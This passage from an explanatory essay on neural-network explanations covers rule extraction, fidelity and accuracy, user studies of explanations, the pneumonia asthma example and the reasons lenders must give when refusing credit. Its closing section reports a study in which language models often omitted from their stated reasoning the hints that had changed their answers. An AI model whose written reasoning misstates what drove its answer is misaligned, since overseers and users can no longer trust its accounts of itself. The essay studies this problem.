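| Problem and method | Agreement with the network | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
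| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

(The 99% should not be higher than the 98% beside it, so rounding or averaging has probably affected one of them.)

The last column matters most to someone inspecting a network for faults. When the network made a mistake on a promoter, MofN's rules made the same mistake only one time in ten. An expert could approve every rule and still learn almost nothing about where the network goes wrong. The networks made few mistakes on their training examples, so these percentages are rough, but all four are low.

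Readability also suffered. One of MofN's nine rules multiplies the number of matches with one DNA pattern by 3.8, adds 3.0 times the matches with a second, subtracts 3.0 times the matches with a third and checks whether the result is above 10. This is a weighted sum with a threshold, so the rule is itself a small neural unit. Towell and Shavlik call their rules "somewhat murky", but reasonably prefer them to a network with 3,000 connections. SUBSET's individual rules are often easier to read, but when Towell and Shavlik cut the list of rules to a printable length, about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

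Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, went much further towards simplicity. A unit with 20 yes/no inputs has over 46 billion possible rules of the "at least M of N" kind, but if the inputs are coded as +1 and -1, their method has to compare only 110 of them with the actual weights. Their one-line promoter rule classifies a sequence as a promoter if at least 5 of 13 particular letters are in the right places. It was correct for 87.6% of new sequences, compared with 94.2% for the network. A biologist may well accept that loss of accuracy for a rule she can remember, but the rule is plainly an incomplete account of the network.

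### Copying the network's mistakes

Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the network is wrong, because rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and concludes that researchers had been mixing up two goals. In his view, someone who wants an accurate classifier that people can read should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy and not be pleased when the rules do better than the network.

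TREPAN shows how large the conflict can be. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, designed it to treat the network as a black box. It generates cases, has the network classify them and builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests, that imitates the classifications. They limited each tree to 15 tests to keep it readable. All the figures below come from new cases, and the "ordinary tree" is one that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data.

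| Problem | Network correct | TREPAN's tree correct | Ordinary tree correct | TREPAN agrees with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The promoter and voting problems have only two possible answers, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. We can therefore calculate how many of the network's mistakes the tree shares. The promoter network was wrong in 9.4% of all cases. The tree corrected the mistake in about 5.7% of all cases and repeated it in about 3.7%, so it reproduced only about four in ten of the network's mistakes. On voting it reproduced about eight in ten. The overall fidelities of 86% and 96% don't show these proportions, so an audit that relies on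 extracted rules also needs the fidelity on the network's mistakes.

Zhou's distinction also suggests a simpler course for a builder of expert systems. If the extracted rules are as accurate as the network and a specialist has approved them, the builder can replace the network with the rules. The explanation then describes the program that makes the decision. If the rules are clearly less accurate, the network has to stay, and the specialist's approval of the rules does not extend to the network.

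In 2025 and 2026, rule extraction continues mainly as a part of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Current verifiers could check each of Levey's candidate rules exactly, so loose bounds would no longer hide valid rules in a network as small as his, but this would not shorten the list. Zhou notes that extracting rules is in many cases NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Nobody has turned a large language model into a list of rules that a person could read. For large networks, it is more practical to explain one decision at a time, or to imitate the network with a smaller model, as TREPAN did, and then check how often the two disagree.

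## Finding out whether explanations help the people who read them

A program can measure how faithfully an explanation describes a network without a human reader. But a faithful explanation may describe a network that is wrong about the world, and a doctor who reads it may make no better decisions than before. An evaluation therefore needs to test whether the explanation matches the network, whether it matches the world, and whether it improves the reader's decisions.

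A rule for the lemonade network's doubtful hydrogen diagnosis, for example, would accurately describe how the network behaves but probably not how the factory does. The operator might notice that the rule leaves out the hydrogen gauges and look for another fault, or she might start work on the hydrogen supply with more confidence than before. Only an experiment with operators can show which is more likely.

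### What physicians said they wanted

Early builders mostly relied on what users said they wanted. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians about computer systems that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and local physicians. The physicians rated 15 statements about what such a system should be able to do, from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

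| The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | -0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | -0.80 |

Explanation ranked first among the 15 demands. Participants who filled in the questionnaire again after the course demanded more overall, with the average rising from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of importance stayed the same.

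Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians will reject a system that gives advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate. The survey doesn't establish this, because nobody in it used a system or turned down advice, and its statements about accuracy covered only perfect accuracy. A physician can reasonably accept that a system will sometimes be wrong and still prefer an accurate system without explanations to a mediocre one with them.

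The sample was also unusual because MYCIN was developed at Stanford and more than half the physicians had chosen to attend a course on the subject. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect a markedly different result nationwide, but conceded in a footnote that they could not generalize with certainty.

### Twenty auditors and six conclusions

More than a decade later, there was still little evidence that explanations affected what users believed. Ye and Johnson tested this on 20 practising auditors in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995). All had more than six years of experience, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation. They read a simulated expert system's conclusions, which the experimenters had written, about the accounts of an imaginary medical products company.

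The auditors rated how strongly they believed each of six conclusions, read an explanation and then rated the conclusion again. There were three kinds of explanation:

- A trace lists the steps the system took, as MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW did.
- A justification gives the reason behind a step, such as the fact that tetracycline blackens children's teeth.
- A strategy explanation describes the overall plan that determined how the system used its knowledge.

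Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' beliefs the most. The if-then rules that MACIE prints are closest to a trace rather than a justification. A neural expert system's weights don't contain the information a program would need to compose a justification, so somebody who knows the subject has to write it.

All 20 auditors were in one group, and no control group rated the conclusions twice without reading an explanation. Some of the change in ratings could therefore have come from the auditors thinking about a conclusion for longer or guessing what the experimenters hoped to see. But these effects would not easily account for the difference between the three kinds of explanation.

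### Why acceptance is a poor measure

Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in fields like auditing, where decisions have serious consequences and nobody can easily check whether they are correct. Greater acceptance is hardest to interpret in these fields. An explanation that makes wrong advice more convincing does harm.

Lacave and Díez argue that expert systems need explanations because without them users could not reject wrong advice and would be reluctant to accept right advice. A single acceptance rate does not separate these two effects. In the invented figures below, a system advises a doctor on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. When she rejects right advice, her own decision is wrong, but when she rejects wrong advice, she finds the right answer half the time.

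| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 64 | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| All advice accepted | 70 | 86 | 74 |
| Correct final decisions | 71 | 69 | 81 |

Researchers who measured only acceptance would choose the persuasive explanation, although the doctor makes slightly fewer correct decisions with it than with no explanation. Only the informative explanation leads to more correct decisions than the 80 the doctor would get by following the system blindly.

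Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems*, treat persuading users and helping them decide well as separate aims. They reviewed 217 papers and found that results on helping users decide well varied the most. Under persuasion, they list a study by Ye of explanations in auditing, in which justifications were the most persuasive. Tan and colleagues compared the same three kinds of explanation in a shopping aid and found that traces did best at helping people choose well. The two results don't contradict each other, since shoppers and auditors have different tasks, but a builder can't assume that the most convincing explanation is also the most useful.

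### Explanations and confidence figures when the advice is wrong

Several studies in the same review are relevant to wrong advice. Ehrlich and colleagues showed people a score for how well each option matched the situation, and at first found no overall effect. A closer analysis showed that the scores helped only when the correct answer was among the system's recommendations. Gönül and colleagues found that long explanations and confidently worded ones were more persuasive, so a system that words every answer confidently will also make people more likely to accept its mistakes.

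Confidence figures can also help. In an experiment, Wang and colleagues had a simulated robot report its confidence along with its sensor data. This improved people's decisions when the robot's ability was low and made no difference when it was high. That makes sense, because people lose little by always following a reliable robot.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how misleading AI advice affected 457 hospital clinicians in a study published in *JAMA* in 2023. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. An ordinary AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it also explained its advice by highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray it had used. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between 11.3 and 9.1 points could be due to chance, so the explanations gave the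 clinicians little or no protection from biased advice.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eye movements while they judged an AI system's suggested changes to a shift plan. People said they valued the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted a suggestion or how confident they were in their decisions. They looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan itself, where they could have checked the suggestion.

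The paper concludes that the explanation replaced checking and mainly reassured people. It compares this with research on "placebic" explanations, in which giving any reason at all raises trust. An unchanged acceptance rate could also mean that people accepted more good suggestions and fewer bad ones, though the eye movements make this less likely. Some of the failure was due to layout. Three participants never noticed the explanations, and two others found them too wordy.

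The system can also give no advice when it is unsure, much as MACIE leaves some units undecided. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compares people whose AI adviser sometimes abstained with people whose adviser never did. Abstention made experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, but made non-experts less willing.

The experts in the two groups accepted advice at almost the same rate until the first abstention, so being told that the system might abstain did not cause the change in their behaviour. The paper also reports no evidence that the experts valued the remaining advice more because it was scarcer.

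If a system abstains mainly where it would often be wrong, its remaining advice deserves more trust than before. In that case, the experts reacted sensibly, while the non-experts lost trust in a system that had become more reliable. A hospital that gives the same cautious system to specialists and patients may therefore find that the specialists trust it more and the patients trust it less.

These studies suggest how researchers could have tested whether explanations from MACIE or KnowledgeNet helped users. The test would include cases in which the network is wrong, and the researchers would count separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. One group would get the real explanation, another would get none, and a third would get an empty one, such as "the system recommends this because the data support it". If the empty explanation worked as well as the real one, users would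 be responding to the presence of a reason rather than its content.

### The asthma rule

An accurate explanation of a network can mislead even a careful reader if the network learned from misleading data. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could safely treat the others at home. Cooper and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight kinds of model, trained on 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352, of whom about 11% died. The neural network had 63 inputs, eight hidden units and roughly 600 weights.

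One of the other methods, which produced if-then rules, learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average.

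Suppose that 20% of these asthma patients would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care. The records contain only the 5% death rate, so a model trained on them will rate asthma patients as low-risk. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would withdraw the intensive care that had kept the risk low.

Testing on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem. Those patients also went to intensive care, so the prediction of 5% would be right, and the model could be accurate and well calibrated. MACIE could print a faithful rule that gives asthma as a reason for low risk. A doctor who saw the rule would probably find it strange, which is the advantage of showing it. But she would have to work out the cause herself, because the network has no record of a patient with the same illness who got different treatment.

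The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same asthma pattern as the rules. They could have removed the asthma input or retrained the network without asthma patients, but they decided against using the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also have received more intensive care and therefore looked safer than they were. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, as a network without hidden units does. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

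This caution sacrificed little accuracy on the data that Cooper and colleagues describe. The differences between logistic regression and the other seven models were too small to be statistically reliable, although the network had a much larger lead on another dataset. Correcting the weight is not entirely straightforward either. Setting it to zero treats asthma patients as average, which still understates their risk, and we can't tell from the data how far above zero it should be.

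Nearly two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model that was more accurate on the same 14,199 patients. It adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect each part on a graph. The model reproduced the asthma pattern and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. These patients may have sought care earlier or received more of it.

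*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, explains that the older rules contained nothing about chest pain or heart disease. The researchers believe the neural network had learned these patterns as well as the asthma one. If they had deleted the asthma rule, corrected the network to match and put it into use, they would have missed the other two patterns. A readable model can help researchers find problems in a network trained on the same data, but it can't show that they have found them all.

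Readers can also see a pattern without knowing what it means. In the newer model, the risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in insurance or activity. The second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues offer these explanations as possibilities to investigate, but a less careful reader could easily take the first plausible one as confirmation that the model is right.

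### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, telling applicants that they failed to achieve a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that the regulation makes no exception for complicated models.

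The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to describe accurately the factors it considered or scored. It doesn't set a number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. So the explanation has to match the model, but it doesn't have to show that the model's reasoning is sound.

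The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons in a scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. For a network without hidden units, Levey's Decision Explanation makes the first comparison when it replaces an input with its mean.

The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a lender requires 65 points, and an applicant has 50:

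| | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Payment record | 30 | 42 | 40 |

The applicant's income is the main reason for the refusal when she is compared with all applicants, but her payment record is the main reason when she is compared with those who just passed. In the first comparison, her income is 20 points below average and her payment record is only 12 points below. When there are a dozen factors and the refusal letter has room for four, the choice of method can determine which ones are mentioned.

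The letter can help her find a mistake. If it lists overdue payments and she has never missed one, she knows what to dispute. The letter is much less useful for planning her next application. Under the commentary, the lender can write just "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, and doesn't have to state how many points she was missing. If she raised her payment record to the 40 points of applicants who barely passed, her total would be 60 and the lender would refuse her again.

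A list of reasons also doesn't show how they combine. In the earlier loan network, a home and savings can substitute for each other, and an applicant with neither is refused. Levey's method would correctly list the missing home and the missing savings as the main reasons, but the applicant might conclude that she needs both, when either would be enough. A table like Klimasauskas's, made for her application, would better show her what she needs, but only while the lender keeps the same model and her other details stay the same.

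### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write the kind of fluent justification that Ye and Johnson's auditors found most convincing, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers could detect the omissions because they knew what the model answered without the hint. Levey's check works in much the same way, by removing an input and seeing what changes. Levey's contributions can also mislead, as they did for the home and the savings, but each is calculated from the network's weights. A language model's stated reasons are more text from the same model, and nothing in the way it produces them guarantees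 that they match what determined the answer.
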